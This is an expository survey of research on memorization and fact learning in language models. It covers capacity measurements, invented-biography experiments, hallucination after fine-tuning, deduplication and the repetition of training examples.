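Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks with DistilBERT, a small pretrained model. They scored the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model's answer would change if one example counted slightly less. This required only a single trained model instead of thousands. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model five times.

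One of the tasks was to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. Removing the 30% of training sentences with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for random removal. The gap is similar to ImageNet's, but it is only about 13 of 1,821 test sentences. On the other two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting questions by topic, removing memorized examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal did.

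The memorized film reviews were atypical. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorized negative sentences, but only 15% in the least memorized ones. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one of the most memorized examples required knowing that an iPod is an mp3 player. That pair of terms occurred only once in the training data for the task. However, DistilBERT had already been trained on a large amount of other text, which may have included the pair.

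These tasks have a fixed set of labels, but Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the subsampling method to next-word prediction. They took about two million documents from each of three collections (news, web pages and Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. A document's counterfactual memorization score is the difference in the share of its tokens predicted correctly between models trained with the document and models trained without it.

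The models trained on news predicted 47.6% of the tokens in their own training documents and 31.1% in new ones, which implies an average score of about 0.17. The highest-scoring documents were unusual ones, such as tables, text in capitals and documents in several languages, followed by reports of specific events. Two nearly identical articles about stock options scored only 0.04, because models that weren't trained on one of them had usually been trained on others made from the same template. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Tests of verbatim memorization show the opposite trend, since models reproduce repeated passages more often.

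Zhang and colleagues also measured the influence of training documents on new ones. Most new documents depended hardly at all on any single training document. The exceptions show how the benefit of memorizing a text shrinks as the wording changes:

| New document compared with the training document | Memorization | Influence | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.38 | 0.38 | 100% |
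| Almost identical report on another website | 0.17 | 0.12 | 73% |
| Same hockey game, slightly different wording | 0.14 | 0.07 | 47% |
| Same food recall, separate report | 0.21 | 0.04 | 17% |

The last column is the influence divided by the memorization score. It roughly corresponds to the coupling in Feldman's theorem, which determines how much memorizing an example helps. Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate different levels of influence, so the percentages are not typical. Documents with memorization scores above 0.4 generally had less influence than those with somewhat lower scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the high-scoring documents are low-quality text that a model can learn only by memorizing and that doesn't help with other text.

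The text experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the theory less strongly than the image experiments do. They did not remove the most memorized documents and measure the total loss of accuracy. They also trained each model for 60 passes through its data, although accuracy on new text began to fall after about five. The later passes increased memorization but made the models worse at prediction overall. When a memorized document did improve a prediction, it usually shared much of its wording with the text being predicted. The models had only about 112 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues expect that in larger models, memorized documents will also help predict texts with a similar meaning but few of the same words.

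### When memorizing exceptions does harm

Memorization can also take the place of learning a better rule. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, illustrate this with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 90% of the cows in the training data stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, and the background is easier to learn than the animal. A network will first learn to classify the photographs by background, so it will misclassify the cows on sand and the camels on grass.

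If the photographs have no individual details, the network can correct these errors only by learning to recognize the animals, which lets it do well on any background. But if each photograph has unique details, such as a pattern of pebbles, the network can use them to memorize the exceptions. This brings its training error to zero, leaving no errors that would make it learn to recognize the animals. Bayat and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier trained this way labels nearly all new photographs by their background.

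Memorization causes this harm when a misleading cue is easier to learn than the real one, the examples contain enough individual detail to memorize the exceptions, and the cue no longer works in new data. Feldman's theorem does not support memorization here, because it assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A learner can also recognize a cow on sand from the animal itself, without memorizing the label. Birthdays cannot be inferred from a rule like this, so memorizing them does not displace one.

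Bayat and colleagues also propose a training method that gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. On a collection of bird pictures, it also lowered estimated memorization, especially for birds on unusual backgrounds. *FairDropout* (2025) has a similar aim and adapts a method for locating memorization inside a network to the problem of misleading cues.

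Bayat and colleagues do not consider all memorization harmful. They trained a model to fit a curve to noisy points, each with only faint details of its own. The model learned the curve and stored the noise as narrow spikes at the training points, which barely affected its predictions elsewhere. When the details were ten times stronger, the model relied on them too much and learned the curve only partly.

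In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that memorization contributed to reasoning errors in a much larger language model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They examined the first faulty step in the model's written reasoning and checked whether the tokens it favored were the most frequent continuations in its training corpus. In one case, the model miscounted the fruits in a list and wrote "appearing 5", a common phrase in the corpus. Frequent continuations of the immediately preceding words were the main influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. Memorization tended to support correct answers on ordinary problems and to contribute to errors on unusual ones.

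Here the model relied on phrases it had seen very often, whereas label memorization concerns examples seen once or a few times. The unusual problems were also harder because they had longer numbers or used base 2, so rarity alone may not explain the errors. The result is a correlation, because Li, Chen and colleagues did not retrain OLMo 2 without the frequent phrases. Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 200 models to get a stable ranking of documents by memorization. A comparable test of OLMo 2 would mean training a 13-billion-parameter model a hundred times or more.

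## Experiments that train language models on invented facts

Invented facts make such retraining unnecessary. If researchers make up a person and pick a birthday at random, a model can give the right date only by having seen it in training or by a lucky guess. The researchers also know how often the model saw the date and in what wording, which they can rarely find out for real facts.

Most of these experiments use invented biographies. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) created up to 20 million people, each with a random name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program turned each person's details into a short paragraph, choosing from 50 templates for each sentence and shuffling the sentences. The same fact could therefore appear 1,000 times in training, hardly ever in the same paragraph twice. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an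 exposure.

Because the details are random, their information content can be calculated from the number of possible values. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, including the year, so a birth date takes 16 bits. All of a person's details together take 47.6 bits.

### How many facts a model can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on only these biographies. They used the probabilities that a model gave to the names and details, ignoring the rest of each sentence, to calculate how many bits it must have stored. After 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models held about 2 bits per parameter and none held more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. After 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit.

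The models could also use the facts they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to answer questions about half of the people, then asked about the other half. Most models answered these questions nearly as accurately as they completed the original sentences.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits. The facts about each person take 47.6 bits, and recording which of 160 million possible names occur in the data adds about 2 bits per person. The model has room for about 40 million people, or about 20 million if each fact appears only 100 times in training.

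Morris and colleagues measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string contained 704 bits of information and no pattern. They then added up how many bits the model cut from the description of each string.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues measures raw storage, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure measures facts that a model can look up by name across different wordings. A model trained on biographies also has to store the sentence templates and how to link a name to a detail, which the 2-bit figure doesn't count. The amount of training also differed. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, a dataset just large enough to fill a model of 7 million parameters would have about 36,000 strings, and the model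 would see each one more than 50,000 times. The 2-bit figure is the safer guide for facts, but if the 3.6-bit figure applied to biographies, the billion-parameter model could hold over 70 million people.

Storing each parameter more precisely adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained parameters to 8 bits without losing facts, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

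Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorize everything in the database Wikidata. Both estimates assume far more repetition than a singleton gets in ordinary training, where a model sees it once per pass.

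### How a model learns a fact

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a 44-million-parameter model as it learned invented biographies. They tested it on each person using wordings it had not seen for that person, so reciting a memorized paragraph did not help. The model quickly learned how common each date and city was overall. It then stopped improving for a long time, at exactly the level of an ideal predictor with no information about individuals. After this plateau, it began to recall facts about particular people. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, because each person then appeared less often.

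During the plateau, the model was learning how to recall facts. Its attention layers, which move information between words, gradually learned to carry the person's name to the place where the model predicts the detail. To check this, Zucchet and colleagues gave an untrained model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, and the new model learned the facts without any plateau.

Uneven frequencies shorten the plateau, since a model can learn how to recall facts in general from a few people who appear often in its training data. When Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person's frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8, a somewhat more even distribution than Zipf's law (α = 1). But uneven frequencies also slow the next stage, because the rarest people appear even less often and the model takes longer to learn facts about them.

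When the model began to recall people from its training data, it also began to give confident, wrong details for people who were not in it. During the plateau, it had spread its probability over all the possible dates, but now it favored particular dates without grounds. This makes it harder to tell when the model should abstain, because a low probability for every date would have been a clear sign that it had not learned the answer. Its confidence still gave some indication, since it was lower on average for unseen people than for those the model had learned.

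### What one exposure leaves behind

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can memorize a passage it has seen once. They took partly trained Pythia models, whose training data are public, and continued training them with and without a few added passages from web pages newer than the original data. After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens in a row, and it reached this peak about 25 to 100 training steps later. When the tokens were in random order, it reproduced about 5. The model reproduced fewer tokens in a row as the batch size (the number of examples processed per step) increased. This experiment used batches of 128, compared with 1,024 in Pythia's original training.

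Huang and colleagues also examined passages that the model could recite although they seemed extremely rare in its training data. Over half were templates whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were number sequences, combinations of frequent phrases, or slight variants of common texts. The model either had seen the text more often than an exact search revealed or could work it out without having seen it.

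These results concern verbatim memorization of long passages. They don't show whether a model can learn a birthday, which takes only a few tokens, from a single obituary. But they suggest that a real model falls well short of Feldman's ideal learner, which stores every singleton perfectly after one exposure.

A model may also store a fact in a form it cannot yet use. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) had models memorize invented pairs such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as who Gene Finley's mother is. In one test with 100 invented authors, a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorized all the pairs in 20 passes. After one pass through 50 of the questions, it answered 98% of differently worded questions correctly. When it was instead fine-tuned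 on one question about one author, repeated eight times, it answered 76% correctly.

More thorough memorization made this easier. After only three passes, the same fine-tuning on 50 questions gave 35%. In terms of Feldman's theorem, the fine-tuning increased the coupling between a stored example and new questions about it, so rote storage that had looked useless became useful. Wu and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to attach a harmful meaning to stored facts, for example by training a model to treat pairs of mothers and children as cases of abuse.

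### Teaching a finished model unfamiliar facts

Developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers after pretraining, and some of those answers contain facts the model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training on such facts. They used real facts about people, places and works because they were concerned that invented ones might have different effects. They classed a fact as unknown to Google's PaLM 2-S model if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts.

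The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, it got worse at answering other questions. When the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on the test set was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across different mixtures, accuracy fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the fine-tuning data made up of unknown facts the model had learned. Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had learned few unknown facts by then.

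*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examines how models respond to questions they cannot answer. The models' wrong answers tended to resemble the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. Developers can therefore change how a model responds when it lacks a fact, for example by making "I don't know" the answer to those unfamiliar questions.

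*Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that also found more hallucination after fine-tuning on unknown facts, in short answers, long texts and individual claims. One possible reason, found by Sun and colleagues and described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that after a model learns a new fact, the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

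The explanation and the remedy have changed more. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They then tested it on other facts that it had known beforehand:

| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 78% |
| Known facts only | none included | 96% |
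| Changing only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of standard | 91% |

Self-distillation penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The model learned nearly all the new facts this way and forgot few old ones, so learning facts late in training need not cause much hallucination. When the model was fine-tuned on a general set of instructions instead of isolated facts, its accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak under standard fine-tuning and 1.7 points under self-distillation.

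Kaplan and colleagues then used invented facts to find out why learning new facts makes a model forget old ones. After learning that the made-up city Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A shortage of capacity would have caused forgetting in both cases, so the main cause seems to be interference between names that the model represents in similar ways. This doesn't refute the account that a model copies the style of its fine-tuning answers, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model used to get right.

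Zucchet and colleagues saw faster damage in their small model. When they fine-tuned it on biographies of new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial collapse.

### Competition between facts and other text

Real training data mix useful facts with other text. Allen-Zhu and Li simulated this by drawing seven eighths of the training text from junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw twice. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, it stored one twentieth as much useful information as it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored only about three quarters as much as a model given 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people many times did not reduce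 how much useful information the model stored.

The loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 when every useful biography began with a special marker, much as a web page might begin with "wikipedia.org". The model learned to use the marker to favor the useful facts, though nobody told it what the marker meant. This result weakens Feldman's case for storing useless singletons.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and found that recall of the biographies jumped abruptly as their share of the text increased. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text. At 40%, it got 80% of the details right. Models of up to 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps. Below the threshold, longer training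 hardly helped. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing how much each bit of storage reduces a model's average prediction error. A bit used to store a fact reduces the error in proportion to how often the fact appears. The first bits used for web text reduce it a lot, and later ones reduce it less and less. A model that minimizes its overall error therefore uses its capacity for web text until another bit there would reduce the error less than a bit used for a fact. In the experiment, all the biographies were equally frequent, so they became worth storing at the same point.

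The theory predicts a minimum frequency for a fact to be worth storing:

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Here M is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly error on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.28 from their measurements of α, and found 1.15 in an experiment with biographies that appeared at different frequencies. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

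This limits how far Feldman's conclusion applies to real models. Unlike his learner, a model with limited capacity can predict better overall by leaving out facts below the threshold, even if it has room for all of them. It will then have to guess or abstain on questions whose answers were in its training data.

Xu and colleagues' theorem about limited capacity implies that rules also compete with facts, and they tested this on small networks of 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters. The data were made-up relations between entities, including 24,704 arbitrary facts and others that followed from them by rules, as "grandmother" follows from "father" and "mother". They set a threshold just low enough for the network to accept every true statement, then counted how many false versions of the arbitrary facts it also accepted.

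With the number of facts held constant, networks that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more falsehoods than networks of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. The smaller networks did best when the training data contained a moderate share of rule-derived facts, while the largest did well with almost any mixture. The results agree with the direction the theorem predicts but do not test its formula, because Xu and colleagues did not measure how much information the networks used for rules and for facts. A single badly learned true statement can also add many falsehoods to their count, because the least confidently learned true statement sets the threshold for acceptance.

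### How invented facts differ from real ones

Nearly all the models in these experiments are small. The largest, which Wu and colleagues used, has 14 billion parameters, less than a fortieth as many as DeepSeek-V3. The capacity figures come from models with at most half a billion parameters, so applying them to large models assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

The uniform wording of the biographies seems to have little effect on capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography in more natural prose, capacity was only slightly lower than with templates. Uniform wording may matter more for the sudden jumps, which Gu and colleagues expect to be less visible in a source like Wikipedia, where facts differ in difficulty and frequency, although each fact would still have its own threshold.

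The largest difference is that invented details are independent of one another. Knowing an invented person's employer doesn't help predict their university, whereas a real biography contains many such clues, and other pages mention the same people and places. These links can reduce the number of bits a model needs to store a real fact, because it can infer part of the fact from them. They can also make the fact easier to damage, as when Bergadena interfered with Milan. Invented biographies therefore represent birthdays and identification numbers better than careers or family ties.

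## Experiments that change how often facts are repeated

The more often the models in these experiments saw an invented fact, the better they stored it. Developers usually delete repeated passages from real training data, a step called deduplication, because repetition wastes training time and makes models recite text. But if ten newspapers print the same obituary of a woman and a filter leaves only one copy, her birthday becomes a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the data.

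Deduplication does not raise the minimum rate of falsehoods that Kalai and Vempala derived from the singleton rate. Their bound assumes independent mentions, so the singleton rate after deduplication better indicates how many people the corpus leaves out. Deduplication may make a fact harder to learn, however, because a model that would have trained on a person's birthday ten times now trains on it once. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that a fact changes a model's parameters in proportion to its frequency. Later training on common text often overwrites the few changes that a rare fact makes.

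### Removing repeated text

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found duplicates in all four standard datasets they examined. One 61-word passage about wedding design occurred 61,036 times in C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. The researchers built two filters. One removes the extra copies of any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. Such strings made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The other filter removes near-duplicates, which are whole documents that differ in less than about a fifth of their text.

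Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters and had them generate text without a prompt. When the training data contained duplicates, over 1% of the generated tokens belonged to passages copied from that data. Removing the duplicates cut this share about tenfold. The models trained on deduplicated data also predicted new text at least as well, although the datasets were up to 19% smaller, and the researchers reported "no observed disadvantages".

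However, their measure of prediction averages over all tokens, and the few tokens of a rare birthday hardly affect it. A model could forget thousands of obscure people without a visible change in the average. Duplicates can also distort the test. In RealNews, 14% of the documents set aside for testing had a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model that had memorized more of the training data would look better at predicting new text than it was.

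The filter for near-duplicates can also delete rare facts. Many of the documents it flagged were pages that a program had filled in from a template, identical except for names, places and dates. In Wikipedia, it paired two pages about different categories of the same award, and many of its other matches were pages of sports results. The words that differ between such pages are the facts. If only one page gives the result of a game and the filter removes that page for resembling another, the corpus loses the result, whereas removing a true copy loses no facts.

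The case for deduplication is strongest for privacy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a passage that appeared ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing nine of the ten copies should therefore reduce how often models recite the passage by far more than tenfold. Existing methods for detecting memorized passages did little better than chance on passages that appeared only once. Deduplication also matters under differential privacy, which limits the influence of a single record but still allows many copies to have a large influence together.

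Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that deduplication is "not universally beneficial", citing earlier work in which models needed memorized facts to answer questions. They also cite Hernandez and colleagues, who found that only intermediate amounts of repetition harm a model's predictions. One conjecture is that, at these amounts, the repeated text is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity.

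### Near-copies that filters miss

Removing near-duplicates has since become routine. *FOLD* (2026), which presents a faster filter for growing datasets, calls this the dominant technique for cleaning text corpora. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and the public dataset SlimPajama among the projects that used it. The developers of RefinedWeb, another public dataset, also removed repeated strings of 50 tokens.

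These filters leave much repetition behind. In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), the same three researchers added artificial 100-token passages, along with altered copies of each, to the training data of four models with roughly one to three billion parameters. They measured how well an outsider could tell from a model's probabilities that it had trained on a passage, then calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect as the altered ones.

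| Change to each copy | What one altered copy is worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |

The figures for insertions come from GPT-Neo, one of the four models. Replacement words that preserved the meaning of the passage strengthened the model's memory only slightly more than words that did not.

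Such near-copies are common. In SlimPajama, which its developers had already deduplicated, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has on average another 3,000 with about a tenth of the text changed. In the 2024 experiments, Shilov and colleagues changed four of the 100 tokens in each copy of a passage. Ten copies altered this way gave a detection score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.59 for a single copy, and 0.5 for guessing. If the four changes are evenly spaced, a filter that looks for repeated 50-token strings misses all the copies.

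More capable models may also respond to shared meaning. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models improve. This need not contradict the findings on small models, because Kazdan and colleagues study whether a document still adds anything to training, while Shilov and colleagues study memory for a particular passage.

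Researchers have also proposed filters that remove documents with similar meanings. These could do the most damage to the learning of rare facts. If two writers each published an obituary of the same woman, such a filter could remove one obituary, even though a model needs independent texts to discard incidental details.

### Repeating examples on purpose

Upweighting repeats chosen examples more often. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested it on bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about real films, each listing an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the singleton rate by making some facts much more frequent than others. As the rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly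 linearly, from about 0 to about 50%.

The direction of this result agrees with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which Miao and Kearns used as a guide without checking whether it held exactly. The rate of falsehoods could stay well below the singleton rate because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate in these models.

Part of the trend may have a simpler cause, the number of different films in the data. A bigram model predicts a film's year from the genre alone, so it can easily combine details of different films. Because the number of statements was fixed, a lower singleton rate also meant fewer films to mix up.

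Miao and Kearns then adjusted trained bigram models by counting the word pairs in some of the statements one extra time. In some cases, doing this for 312 of 5,000 statements halved the rate of falsehoods. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. It disappeared when they repeated every statement, because that left the proportions unchanged.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four pretrained language models on invented biographies of 10,000 people, which a program wrote from four templates with seven details per person. Without upweighting, the models learned faster and made up less when the singleton rate was low. As with the films, a low rate meant fewer different people to learn.

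At a fixed singleton rate of 27.65%, upweighting had its largest reported effect in T5-small. Miao and Kearns trained this model normally for two thirds of the time, then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times in each pass. The rate of false statements in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%.

The timing mattered, and it mattered in opposite ways for two types of model:

| Model | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
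|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

T5 has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output, whereas GPT-2 uses a single network for both, as most current chatbots do. Miao and Kearns attribute the reversal to this difference in architecture, but the experiment cannot establish that, because it included only two models of each type and their pretraining also differed. The 40% reduction was in T5, the less common design, and the same procedure made GPT-2 worse. In their conclusion, Miao and Kearns still recommend repetition in the final stage, and they don't repeat their earlier advice to choose the timing by architecture.

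Miao and Kearns also compared different amounts of repetition. They found the best balance between added compute and benefit when they repeated 15% of the examples five times late in training. Settings that used 2.5 times the normal training compute reduced hallucination by up to 62%. However, the significance tests in the main text compare the models' calibration before and after upweighting, not their hallucination rates.

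### Whether the models knew more

In free generation, the prompt doesn't specify whom the model writes about. The model can therefore make fewer false statements without learning anything new, by writing more often about the people it describes most accurately.

This is a plausible explanation for much of the effect, given the amount of repetition. If 5% of the biographies appear ten times and the rest once, the repeated ones make up about 34% of the training data in the final stage. Suppose the model then writes about people in those proportions, gets the repeated ones right, and is wrong about everyone else as often as before. Its rate of false statements falls by about a third, which is most of the 40% reduction that Miao and Kearns measured, even though its accuracy on the other 95% of biographies hasn't improved.

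They offer a similar explanation, suggesting that upweighting makes a model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it makes fewer of the uncertain claims where rare facts and plausible falsehoods look alike. They warn that a model could keep returning to the repeated facts, and compare this with "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's model that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They don't report in the main text how many different people the models wrote about, so the loss of breadth remains an inference. Such a loss would be an example of the trade-off between validity and breadth that Kalavasis and colleagues analyzed.

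Prompts test a model's knowledge better than free generation does, because the questioner chooses the person. Miao and Kearns gave T5-small the beginning of a sentence about someone's birthday or job and had it complete the sentence. Its accuracy was about the same at the end of training as before the upweighting, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving slowly. Upweighting therefore reduced falsehoods in free generation but prevented some further learning. A user asking about a particular obscure person would do better with the ordinary model. Neither measure tests whether a model admits ignorance.

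Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random, so some of those examples contained facts that the model had already learned well. They propose repeating only singletons, which they regard as the facts most vulnerable to hallucination, but they did not test this. Repeating one woman's obituary would not reduce falsehoods about people absent from the data, which are the falsehoods that the proofs show to be unavoidable.

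Repeating facts that appear only once in the corpus could still help a real model, which often fails to learn a birthday from one exposure. But it would undo the privacy benefit of deduplication for the people the corpus mentions least. If the ratio Kandpal and colleagues found held for obituaries, a model would be about 1,000 times as likely to reproduce one that appeared ten times as one that appeared once.

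Miao and Kearns also leave open whether heavy repetition would weaken skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic. A model trained many times on "17 + 38 = 55" may store the sum instead of learning to add.

### Fewer facts, repeated more evenly

Limited model capacity is another reason to change how often facts appear in training data. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can store, the model recalls fewer facts than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is greater when some facts appear much more often than others, as in a power-law distribution.

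Ye and colleagues propose training on fewer facts and making the frequencies of the rest more even. Their method uses only the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each example. It skips facts that take up space but that the model can't learn, and gives more weight to rarer facts that it can learn. Common facts therefore make up a smaller share of training.

On partly artificial data, the method raised recall to the limit set by the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues also used it to train a 110-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. The model memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities as it did with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text. They report that the method did not harm the model's general language abilities.

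Repeating a rare fact a little more often may achieve nothing if the fact stays below the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on counts alone, because it predicts models' accuracy on factual questions much better when it also considers how specific the knowledge is and how large the model is. It also finds diminishing returns from adding more data.

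Miao and Kearns got fewer falsehoods from more uneven data. Ye and colleagues seem to contradict them because the two papers measure different things. With uneven data, a model learns a few people very well and writes about them most of the time, so most of its statements are true. More even data lets a model of limited size answer questions about more people. Developers could therefore draw opposite conclusions about how to prepare the same corpus, depending on whether they want fewer false sentences in free text or more correct answers about obscure people.

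If the method skips a person's facts, the model can recall them no better than if the corpus had never mentioned that person, and it may make up a birthday unless it abstains. The 1.3-fold gain is in recall, so we can't tell from it how many false answers remain.

### Rewording instead of copying

A developer could also use a language model to rewrite a rare obituary several times, then train on all the versions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support this idea, because repeated exposure helped their models store invented biographies, and nearly all the repetitions were worded differently.

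Rewording should also leak less text than copying. Shilov and colleagues estimate that ten versions of a passage, each with half its tokens replaced, strengthen a model's memory of the original only as much as one or two exact copies would. Their results suggest that models memorize paraphrases mainly through the words the paraphrases share, so thorough rewording would reduce leakage most. But they tested small models, and Kazdan and colleagues' finding suggests that reworded versions may act more like copies in more capable models.

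Rewording the obituary protects its wording but not the woman's birthday, which has to stay the same in every version, and a stranger who asks for the date doesn't need the original sentence. If the rewriting model changes the date by mistake, the trained model may learn the wrong one. None of these studies compares training on copies of rare documents with training on reworded versions of the same documents.

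In the following table, "measured" marks results from the experiments described here, and "inferred" marks effects that one would expect from other results.

| Intervention | Rare-fact recall | Fabricated specifics | Verbatim leakage | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Inferred: lower for facts left with one mention | Inferred: more about those facts, unless the model abstains | Measured: about a tenth as much copied text | Inferred: less output from repeated text, but some facts on template pages lost |
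| Repeating random examples late | Measured for all facts together in T5-small: no lasting gain, and less progress than with ordinary training | Measured: about 40% fewer in T5-small, more in GPT-2 | Inferred: more from the repeated examples | Inferred: narrower |
| Repeating random examples early | Measured for all facts together in T5: error reduced by 1–3% | Measured: little change in T5, 8–10% fewer in GPT-2 | Inferred: more from the repeated examples | Inferred: less narrowing than with late repetition |
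| Repeating only singletons | Inferred: higher | Inferred: fewer about the people repeated, no fewer about absent people | Inferred: much more from rare documents | Inferred: wider |
| Skipping some facts and evening out the rest | Measured for entity facts in general: 1.3 times as many memorized | Inferred: fewer about facts kept, more about facts skipped | Inferred: less from common passages, more from rare ones | Inferred: wider, except for the skipped facts |
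| Rewording rare documents | Measured only on invented biographies: higher with more exposures | Inferred: fewer about the people concerned | Measured in small models: a version with half its tokens replaced adds less than a fifth as much as a copy | Inferred: wider |

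## How errors in released models vary with the rarity of a fact

To test whether a released model makes more mistakes about rarer subjects, researchers can estimate how common each subject is in text and ask the model about it. They cannot change how often a fact appeared in the model's training data.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) builds on two 2023 papers about how a model's accuracy varies with the rarity of a fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention the subject of a question and found that this count correlated strongly with accuracy. Mallen, Asai and colleagues compared subjects by popularity and found that their models could answer reliably from memory only about popular subjects and needed retrieved documents for the rest.

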